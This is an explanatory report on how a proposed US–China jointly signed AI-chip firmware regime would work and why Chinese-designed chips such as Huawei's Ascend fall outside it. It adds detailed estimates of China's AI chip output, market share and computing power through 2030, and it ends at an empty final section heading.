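# Chinese-made AI chips and the reach of a shared US–China chip-key regime

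## How a jointly keyed AI chip would work, and why Chinese chips fall outside it

Under a shared key regime for AI chips, which has been proposed but does not exist, the United States and China would each hold a secret cryptographic key. Chips under the regime would accept new firmware, rules or operating licences only after both governments had signed them. The idea comes from research on how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. That research is mostly about agreements among a group of major states, and a two-country regime is the smallest version.

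An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Developers of the most advanced models link hundreds or thousands of these chips in data centres. The usual example in the technical literature is the H100, designed by the American company Nvidia. Chinese designers of AI chips include Huawei, with its Ascend line, and Cambricon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons why governments try to control AI through chips rather than data or algorithms: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that big training runs need, sellers can withhold chips, and the number of operations used to train a model is a measurable but rough proxy for what it can do.

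### How a chip checks its firmware

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip and manages its basic operations. Whoever controls it controls much of what the owner can do with the chip, so manufacturers protect it with digital signatures.

A signature scheme uses a pair of numbers, a secret signing key and a public key. The holder can publish the public key because nobody can feasibly work out the signing key from it. To sign a file, the holder runs it through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, and then combines the fingerprint with the signing key. The result is a signature that only someone with the signing key can produce and anyone with the public key can check.

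The chip's maker fixes the public key, or a hash of it, in the hardware at the factory. Nvidia describes how its BlueField network processors use such a key to check their firmware at start-up, a process called secure boot. Start-up begins with code in read-only memory that nobody can modify. That code compares a public key with a value in e-fuses, tiny links that the factory burns permanently, and then uses the key to check the first piece of firmware. Each piece checks the next before handing over control. If any check fails, the processor halts or enters a special state.

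Nvidia's AI chips follow the same logic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how a small security processor in the H100 checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for the chip's main controller before launching it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* also describes this check. Some devices add rollback protection, a stored version number that stops the owner from going back to older firmware.

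Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an outsider who wants to change the firmware needs the maker's help, because the chip runs only what its maker has signed. Otherwise, the outsider has to break the signature check. They describe the most common physical attack, in which someone swaps the firmware and disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the check. A chip without countermeasures then accepts the false signature.

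### Two signatures instead of one

The only change joint signing makes to this procedure is that two parties are needed to produce something the chip will accept. There are two ways to arrange this.

The parties can hold separate keys. Petrie and Aarne sketch the signature check in a few lines of code. The chip stores a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and a number *k*. It hashes the new firmware, counts the valid signatures from listed signers, counting each signer only once, and accepts the firmware once the count reaches *k*. For a US–China regime, the list has two signers and *k* is two.

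Or the parties can hold shares of one key. For example, in RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the signature on a fingerprint *h* is *h*ᵈ, leaving out some safeguards. Here *d* is the signing key, and each power or product is replaced by its remainder after division by a large public number. If *d* is split into two random-looking parts, *a* and *b*, with *a* + *b* = *d*, one government can compute *h*ᵃ and the other *h*ᵇ. Multiplying the results gives *h*ᵃ⁺ᵇ = *h*ᵈ, an ordinary signature. Neither government sees *d* or can sign with its share alone.

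With key shares, the chip needs no new checking logic because it still receives a single signature. But if one company or government once held the whole of *d* and split it later, the other side cannot know that the original was destroyed, so the two would have to generate the key jointly from the start. Separate keys avoid that problem, but the designer must build the two-signature check into the part of the chip that nobody can alter.

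### The same update on two chips

Suppose an American designer sells a jointly keyed chip. Its fuses hold an American and a Chinese public key, and its start-up code requires both countries' signatures. The two governments then agree that any training run above a certain number of operations requires notice to the other side. The update would go roughly as follows.

1. Engineers write firmware that contains the rule. Experts from each government read the source code and build the file from it themselves, so that neither has to take the other's word for what the file does.
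2. Each government hashes the file and signs the hash with its own signing key, on equipment that the other side never touches.
3. The designer publishes the file with the two signatures, and data-centre operators install it. Any channel will do, even a memory stick carried to a machine with no internet connection, because the security lies in the signatures.
4. When the chip restarts, it hashes the file and checks one signature against the American key and the other against the Chinese key.
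5. If both match, the chip runs the firmware and applies the rule. If only one matches, the chip rejects the file. Washington cannot slip in a shut-off for Chinese customers, and Beijing cannot drop the rule.

An owner who dislikes a rule could avoid it by not installing the update that contains it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes to prevent this by making each update expire after a limited time, such as three months by the chip's own clock. The chip would then lock down until the owner installs a newer update.

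The two governments may fail to agree on the next update before the current firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, could extend the current firmware in the meantime. With only two signatories, a majority means both, so this compromise isn't available. If an extension needs both signatures, either government can make every chip in the regime lapse by not signing. If it needs only one, a government could publicly agree to a stricter update, then secretly extend the old firmware and use it in its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie see both dangers in larger groups as well and offer partial remedies, such as having chips report which firmware version they run. They also concede that requiring unanimity makes the rules only about as strict as the most risk-tolerant signatory will allow.

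Suppose Huawei fixes its own public key in an Ascend chip and keeps the signing key, as chip makers ordinarily do. An operator loads a version of the same update, rewritten for the Ascend and signed by both governments. The start-up code finds no signature that matches Huawei's key and rejects the file. If Huawei then signs firmware without the rule, the chip accepts it. The United States cannot block that firmware by refusing to sign it, and the Chinese government's signature has no effect unless Huawei chooses to act on it.

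Huawei could sign the jointly approved firmware with its own key, and the rule would then run on Ascend chips. But Huawei could sign a replacement at any time, by its own choice or at the direction of a government with power over it. The United States would be relying on a Chinese promise, perhaps a sincere one, because it could not veto the change.

Older American chips are also unkeyed, but Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for existing accelerators that requires periodic authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Nvidia, which is subject to American law, could sign such firmware for its chips already in use, while no American company can do so for Ascend chips.

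A mechanism fitted from outside would be the only way around the maker's key. Petrie and Aarne discuss parts that an operator could add to finished machines, such as a replacement network card that inspects the traffic and a sealed box around the accelerator. They say such retrofits might be especially important in countries barred from buying Nvidia's newest chips. But the owner has to agree to the retrofit, and the box has to be secure enough to stop the owner from removing it. A retrofit therefore requires China's political consent for each machine instead of Huawei's technical cooperation.

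### Reports, rules and licences

Joint keys could govern three rather different things, and they intrude on a country's freedom to very different degrees.

The mildest is a report about use, known technically as attestation. A chip signs a statement about its own identity, firmware or workload, and a verifier checks it. This needs another key, unique to each chip. On the H100 the factory burns this key into fuses, and Gu and colleagues found evidence that only one security engine on the chip can access it. The verifier checks the signature with a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer and compares the reported firmware with a known good version. Nvidia already sells this service to customers who want to confirm that a chip is genuine and runs authentic firmware. A report for treaty purposes would go further. Each chip could record how many operations it contributed to a model, and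 the chips could then add up their records and release only the statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit. Attestation, too, depends on trusting the manufacturer. A signed statement from an Ascend chip would rest on Huawei's certificate, so a sceptical American verifier would have to trust Huawei.

A rule on use goes further because the chip blocks forbidden work, rather than leaving it to be punished afterwards. The standard example is a cap on the size of training runs.

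The most drastic form of control is permission to operate. The chip needs a signed licence with an end date, and it stops or slows down when the licence runs out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that a remote off-switch has to work this way because the chip's owner controls which messages reach it, and so could block a command to stop but cannot forge a permission to continue. If either government's signature is enough for a licence, a chip is disabled only when both refuse to sign, so neither government can switch off the other's chips alone. If a licence needs both signatures, either government can switch off any keyed chip, including those in the other's data centres.

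### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed design for this is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set it out in April 2025 in a three-part study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The design adds a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors the data and instructions passing between them, and signs statements about that traffic. The enclosure surrounds both processors and the memory. If someone tries to break in, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys and, optionally, the burning of many microscopic fuses, which makes the AI chip useless.

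The guarantee processor is separate to make it easier to trust. An AI chip is very complicated and full of trade secrets. Gu and colleagues report that much of the H100's security design is undocumented, so researchers have to reconstruct it from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. A foreign government could hardly rely on such a chip for its security. The guarantee processor can be small, simple and open to inspection, and inspectors can examine samples under a microscope to confirm that the factory followed the design.

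The agreement could require the parties it names to approve updates to the guarantee processor. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every signatory state must approve each update, and the factory loads those states' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Petrie and Aarne also allow approval by a set number of members of a larger group, with a higher threshold for changing the whole system than for making small adjustments within agreed limits.

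David Dalrymple, who conceived FlexHEG, originally imagined chips that would enforce an agreed set of rules entirely on their own, with no inspections, no registry of owners, and built-in limits on what future rules could demand. The 2025 study, which he co-wrote, judges this probably infeasible for early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and nobody could justify trusting hardware that much without a record in the field. The revised proposal would involve occasional physical inspections, and automatic enforcement would be optional, with reporting alone as the main alternative.

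Petrie, Aarne and colleagues are confident that some variant of the design is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and less sophisticated rules, and say that a very high standard of physical security could take several years. Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimate that a version inside the accelerator would take longer, with one to four years to change the leading designs and then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts, or between the end of 2028 and early 2033 if work had started in the month they published. They are interested in retrofits largely because they want to meet the 2027 date.

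### What exists and what does not

Chips already on sale have much of what a jointly keyed chip would need. Nvidia has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre chips since the V100. With the H100's generation, it added an on-chip root of trust (the fixed starting point for all later checks) and a start-up sequence that leaves a record for attestation. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), noted that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to complete the remaining work, with most of the difficulty in protecting the chips against physical tampering.

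Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". The ratings below are those relevant to a shared key regime.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation and licensing that build on commercial security hardware | Near-term |
| The same, with resistance to a state that has the chip in its hands | Requires R&D |
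| Verifiable claims from a flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

For the bottom row, Ansari notes that no prototype exists, but the cryptography is the easy part, since any competent engineer can write a check for two signatures. He lists as open questions who guards the keys, who can be a signatory, what happens when a signatory fails to respond, and how much delay the approval adds. He does not rate joint signing of firmware on its own. A regime that covered only firmware updates would need approvals every few months instead of before each large run, so it might be somewhat nearer than "speculative" suggests, though it would still need hardware that can withstand tampering by its owner.

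That requirement separates the middle rows of the table from anything Nvidia sells. Commercial security features protect a customer's data from the data centre's operator and other customers. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the chip. Under a shared key regime, the state hosting the chip may have the strongest motive to open the package. Ansari would accept imperfect protection, since even a state laboratory cannot edit thousands of chips one at a time, and would have the hardware show traces of tampering for inspectors to find. He considers a backdoor added at the design stage or the factory more dangerous, because it would reach every chip in a production run.

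All of these ratings concern chips whose makers take part. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by returning to chips without the mechanism. China would not need to return to them, because its designers already make chips without the mechanism, in disputed but growing numbers. Aarne and Petrie add that most policy goals require some assurance that all relevant actors follow the rules, and a country with its own AI chips and AI developers is clearly a relevant actor.

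Better engineering of keyed chips does not remove that difficulty, which raises three questions. How useful would a shared key regime be if it covered only American-designed chips? Would China build the mechanism into its own chips, and could it prove to the United States that it had? Which side gains bargaining power as China's chip supply grows and Chinese buyers depend less on Nvidia?

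## How many AI chips China makes and how much computing power they provide

Chinese designers shipped about a million AI chips in the first half of 2026, roughly half of the AI chips that reached Chinese buyers. Most of the Chinese chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei, the largest maker, will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia over the whole year.

### The makers and the production chain

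Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The figure comes from the market-research firm IDC, as reported by Reuters in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Alibaba's chip-design unit, T-Head, had 7% of all shipments, Cambricon had 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin had 4%, and Hygon had 3%. IDC tracks six more Chinese makers.

Chinese AI chipmakers sell in different ways. Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) describes Huawei as selling whole systems that combine processors and network equipment. Alibaba rents out T-Head's Zhenwu chips through its cloud, where more than 650 outside customers use them, and plans to mass-produce the next model in early 2027. Cambricon appeals to buyers who want a specialist supplier.

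These companies design chips and pay others to make them, though Huawei is also building factories. Production starts at a foundry, which prints circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. SMIC is China's leading foundry. A packaging firm then mounts the finished logic dies beside the memory on a densely wired base. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, counts packaging among China's strengths because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done this work for foreign customers for decades. The best AI chips use HBM, which is made by stacking memory dies and connecting them through the stack. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to do this.

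JP Morgan analysts estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, takes about three months on similar technology.

### Why the market shares disagree

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2026 range from a third to nothing.

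The research firm IDC gives the highest estimate of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, about 34%. It counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of the year, down 44% from a year earlier, in a market of 2.008 million. The brokerage Bernstein had forecast a much steeper fall in Nvidia's share, from 66% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Bernstein expected Huawei to reach about 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*. TrendForce, another research firm, expects Chinese designers to take nearly 90% of sales. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May that his company's share had dropped to zero. In September Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, claimed that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China.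 Huawei conceded that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews.

| Who | Kind of figure | Nvidia | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Units shipped, all AI chips, first half of 2026 | 34% | Huawei 28%, the next four 19% |
| Bernstein | Forecast for 2026 | About 8% | Huawei about 50% |
| TrendForce | Forecast for 2026, high-end chips | About 10%, with AMD and other foreign makers | Nearly 90% |
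| Jensen Huang | Statement, May 2026 | Zero | None given |
| Eric Xu | Claim, September 2026 | Behind Huawei | Huawei first |

The figures disagree partly because some are forecasts and others are counts. TrendForce predicted in December 2025 that Chinese chips would take about half of the high-end market in 2026, then raised this to nearly 90% by August. Such a large revision in eight months suggests that the forecast depends heavily on what the US and Chinese governments allow Nvidia to sell.

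The estimates also differ in which chips they count. TrendForce counts only high-end chips, while IDC counts everything it classes as an AI accelerator. This made little difference in 2025. Unit figures published by the Chinese news site Guancha put that year's total at 4 million chips, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 160,000 from AMD, which leaves Chinese makers with about 41%, compared with 45% in TrendForce's estimate. But Nvidia's legal business in China has since moved towards weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American export rules, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. A count of high-end chips may leave these cards out. IDC seems to expect some of them to arrive, because it forecasts a fall of only 9% for GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia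 sells) over the full year, after a 26% drop in the first half.

Huang's figure of zero refers to official sales of advanced chips. When he spoke, Nvidia had American licences to sell its H200 in China but had not delivered any. It later began shipping small batches, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Smugglers and middlemen also bring in chips that do not appear in Nvidia's accounts of its Chinese sales. IDC did not specify which products its figure of 678,000 covers, or whether it includes the B200 and B300, which smugglers bring into China despite a US ban.

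Counts of Nvidia chips in China also differ greatly depending on whether they include chips stored in Hong Kong or only those in data centres. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That is nearly nine-tenths of the number of Nvidia chips in IDC's half-year count, though nothing shows that IDC included them.

Measuring by value would probably put Nvidia's share above IDC's 34%, further from Bernstein's 8%. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, or about $8,000 a chip if it ships 1.5 million. The order for the RTX Pro 5500, one of Nvidia's weaker products, has a sticker price of more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. Bernstein's figure for 2025 is also well below the 55% in the Guancha data, so Bernstein must be counting something different.

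Huawei's own claim is easier to reconcile with IDC's figures. Huawei was 106,000 chips behind Nvidia in the first half of the year and growing fast, so it could well have been ahead by September.

IDC's figures are the best guide to unit numbers because they count chips already shipped by every large maker. By that count, between 47% and 66% of the chips were Chinese, depending on how much of the remainder came from AMD and other foreign firms. Even if TrendForce's forecast of a 90% Chinese share proves right, the total market could be smaller. Tom's Hardware calculates that to supply 90% of a market that stayed at 4 million chips, Chinese makers would have to increase their output by 1.96 million chips in a single year, to 2.2 times its 2025 level, which it considers close to impossible.

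### Turning chips into computing power

A count of units gives an Ascend 950 the same weight as an Nvidia B300, which is rated nearly seven times as fast. Epoch AI's 2026 model corrects for this by converting Huawei's and Nvidia's output into an equivalent number of H100s.

The conversion divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on FP8 numbers, an 8-bit format common in AI. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. The older Ascend 910C cannot process FP8 directly, so Epoch compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers instead.

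Epoch bases its estimate of how many chips Huawei can make on the supply of memory. Each Ascend model works only with certain kinds of memory, so the supply of those kinds limits how many chips of that model Huawei can make. The 950PR uses memory that is slower than HBM and probably similar to the LPDDR found in phones. Huawei aims it at the stage in which an AI model reads the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT combines the same logic dies with HBM, which makes it suitable for training and for generating answers.

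| Chip and its memory | Epoch's estimate for 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C, foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

In the last column, only the total comes from Epoch. The figures for each chip are rough estimates that count each 950 as half an H100 and assign the rest of the total to the 910C. By these estimates, chips with foreign HBM make up a third of Huawei's units and about 43% of its computing power.

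Epoch estimates Nvidia's worldwide output at 5.9 million chips, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the power, so their total computing power is under 4% of Nvidia's. At the edges of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, the share rises to 6%. Epoch also assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese firms produce. If so, China's whole industry produces about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

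The inputs vary in quality. The figure of 750,000 950PR chips is a target that the press attributes to Huawei. The estimate of smuggled memory is close to a guess, as Epoch admits. Epoch looked at the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, treated the unusual part as smuggling, and converted it to memory at $15 a gigabyte. But the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Given IDC's first-half figure, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 in the second half to reach that total, which is a lot but plausible for a company whose shipments had almost doubled in a year. An error of a few hundred thousand chips would not move Huawei far from 4%.

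The conversion to H100s is more debatable. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch counts it as half an H100. Most of the difference seems to come from the number format. The 950PR reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support. The H100 reaches about the same speed with 8-bit numbers. Whether that makes the two chips equal depends on whether a model still works well at 4-bit precision.

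Peak speed is also a poor measure of some work. When a model generates an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and the Ascends are less far behind in memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic. The 950DT has about 15% of the B300's peak speed but half its memory bandwidth. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published figures for its own software on the 950DT. According to *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, the chip has 30% to 40% of the performance of Nvidia's B200 when running models, and is slightly ahead of the H200. This is not a controlled test, because DeepSeek tuned the software for Huawei's hardware and Chinese journalists compared its figures with test results that Nvidia had published separately. Still, the comparison suggests that Epoch's measure understates what the newer Ascends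 can do in everyday use of AI models.

### Memory, wafers and the end of the stockpile

Huawei has depended on foreign parts more than its sales figures show. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. They also found that Chinese buyers had acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of new American controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stacks left for 280,000 chips, plus another 150,000 because it had used smuggled memory in place of some of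 the stockpile, and that it would use up the rest during the year.

Patel and colleagues at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought CXMT could supply about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 alone was almost twice that. One reason is that the stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues had assumed. The other is that Huawei designed its best-selling chip, the 950PR, around slower memory, which they had considered but dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. Forecasts that treat HBM as a fixed limit on Chinese chip production can therefore be too low, although the extra chips are less useful for training.

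From 2027 the supply of chips for training will depend on Chinese HBM and whatever buyers can smuggle. In October 2026, people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that the company would start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. They said only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix. One of them said the memory performed more like the previous generation. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller makers had by then raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% because of memory costs.

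In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. Huawei has been deploying the 950DT, which uses HBM, since August, but it does not name the memory supplier. Either Chinese HBM production is larger than the trade press believes or Huawei relies more on foreign memory than Epoch assumes.

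CXMT has ample factory capacity and money. Its three plants can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and projects under way or in negotiation could raise the total above 600,000. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan (about $19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss the year before. But that profit comes from ordinary memory, which is expensive at the moment, and CXMT gives up those margins on each wafer it moves to HBM. The company may therefore need pressure from Beijing to switch quickly.

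Logic dies are a smaller problem. The Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 of them. To illustrate SMIC's yields, Epoch assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect density, about 35% of the larger Ascend dies would work, which gives around 50 good dies, or 25 chips, per wafer. By this rough calculation, Epoch's estimate of 1.07 million Ascend 950s would require about 3,500 wafers a month before packaging losses.

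SMIC has far more capacity for advanced chips than the Ascend 950 needs. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Ascend 950 would use about 6% of the 2026 figure. The same yield calculation explains why Huawei chose smaller dies. The 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and only about 18% of dies that size would work.

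Other figures for SMIC's capacity are difficult to compare. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to increase production of SMIC's most advanced chips fivefold within two years to 100,000 wafers a month, and to half a million by 2030. That implies a starting point of 20,000, less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimate. SMIC publishes only a total for all its technologies. *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that this total was 1.117 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, with 97.3% of capacity in use. SMIC counts in 200-millimetre wafers, so the total equals about 496,000 of the larger 300-millimetre wafers that AI chips need, and the advanced lines would account for an eighth of that.

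SMIC's rising sales aren't a reliable sign of more AI chips either. When it reported record revenue for that quarter, its co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited demand for AI-related products. The state-run Global Times reported his remarks in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). But the article's examples were controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, a type common in power supplies.

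Huawei's own factories could add a lot to this. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs several plants that nominally belong to other companies. They estimate that its network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some reports they cite suggest that these plants could outproduce SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware mentions two dedicated plants, with unclear ownership, that could exceed the capacity of SMIC's comparable lines once fully running. These are claims about capacity, and until more HBM arrives, there would be little of it to pair with the extra logic dies.

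### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch's main forecast estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of this memory at first and 65% by 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. Epoch also adds the output of XMC, a much smaller memory maker, and allows five months between the start of an HBM wafer and a finished Ascend chip.

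Huawei is projected to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of the nearly 100 million Nvidia would make that year. Its output would provide 3.2% as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei comes mostly from having more memory in 2026, but by 2028 getting more computing power from each gigabyte matters almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 its advantage in memory falls to 11 times, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times. As Huawei falls further behind on computing power per gigabyte, extra memory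 does less to close the gap.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei split its next chip, the Ascend 960, into two versions and brought the training version forward by three quarters, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand. The training version is now due in early 2027 and the other in the third quarter of that year. The Ascend 970 should follow in 2028 with 288 gigabytes of memory. Epoch expects it to be the first Ascend to come close to the B200, which Nvidia introduced in late 2024.

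SMIC has no access to the most advanced lithography machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors per unit of area as TSMC can. Huawei has to compensate with larger dies or more dies in each package. It also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend to use it is not due until 2030. Nvidia is likely to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

Epoch offers only a rough scenario for 2030, in which Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The 2 million figure is generous, since one of the higher estimates of total Chinese capacity in 2030 is 1.4 million wafers. The scenario also assumes a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. Still, it shows how quickly output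 could grow, since even the low end is about fourteen times what Huawei makes in 2026.

Patel and colleagues are more impressed by China's manufacturing, though they agree about memory. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if HBM were not a limit. By Epoch's conversion, that would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output that year. They also stressed that CXMT might improve faster than they assumed. The two groups therefore disagree more about how long HBM will hold China back than about the present, and CXMT's yields in 2027 should be the best early evidence of whose view is closer to right.

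### Software and large clusters

Nvidia's customers write software for CUDA, its programming platform, which has matured over many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, appeared in 2018 and is much harder to work with. Epoch says DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips when it could not complete a training run.

Software support for the Ascend has improved since then. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to the Ascend, and later published the code it uses to run models on Huawei's chips so that other developers can copy it. Epoch thinks this could start a cycle in which Chinese developers find faults in CANN, Huawei fixes them, and more developers start using it. But most of the progress so far has been in running finished models. Analysts told the Associated Press in mid-2026 that training leading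 Chinese models still depended on Nvidia.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs at high speed, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Xu says customers have installed more than 1,000 such systems over the past year or so, which would be at least 384,000 chips if all are full-sized. The next version connects 8,192 Ascend 950s, equal to about 4,100 H100s on paper. Distant chips in a system this large have to share connections, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows them down. Xu says the version for training was still in testing in late 2026, and that volume deliveries were due at the end of the year or early in 2027.

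Companies that ordered the 950DT in the autumn of 2026 were given delivery dates in the second half of 2027. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. That is half the number of 950DTs that Epoch estimates will be produced in 2026. The installation would give DeepSeek the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s in one place, and Epoch says that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips. China could therefore have a cluster large enough for frontier work even with a national total of a few percent of Nvidia's output, if the software allows it.

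### Exports and rented chips

Nearly all of these chips stay in China. Xu said in September that Huawei cannot meet demand at home, gives priority to Chinese customers and plans no expansion abroad for now, although it supplies a limited number of foreign buyers. Brady Wang, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, expects Chinese chips to gain market share in regions such as Southeast Asia once capacity grows and prices fall.

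Huawei also serves foreign customers without shipping hardware. In November 2026, it and several Chinese partners opened a 950DT cluster in Shantou, a port on the southern coast, next to the landing point of several undersea cables. Foreign users send in their data, the chips process it in China, and the results go back over the cables. The project cost about $150 million, which is tiny by industry standards.

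Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, which are not included in counts of shipments to China. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The estimate came before new American rules against remote access took effect on 19 November. If the rules work, demand will shift towards chips inside China, where Huawei already has a year's worth of orders it cannot fill.

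## The case that a shared regime is worth little without Chinese chips

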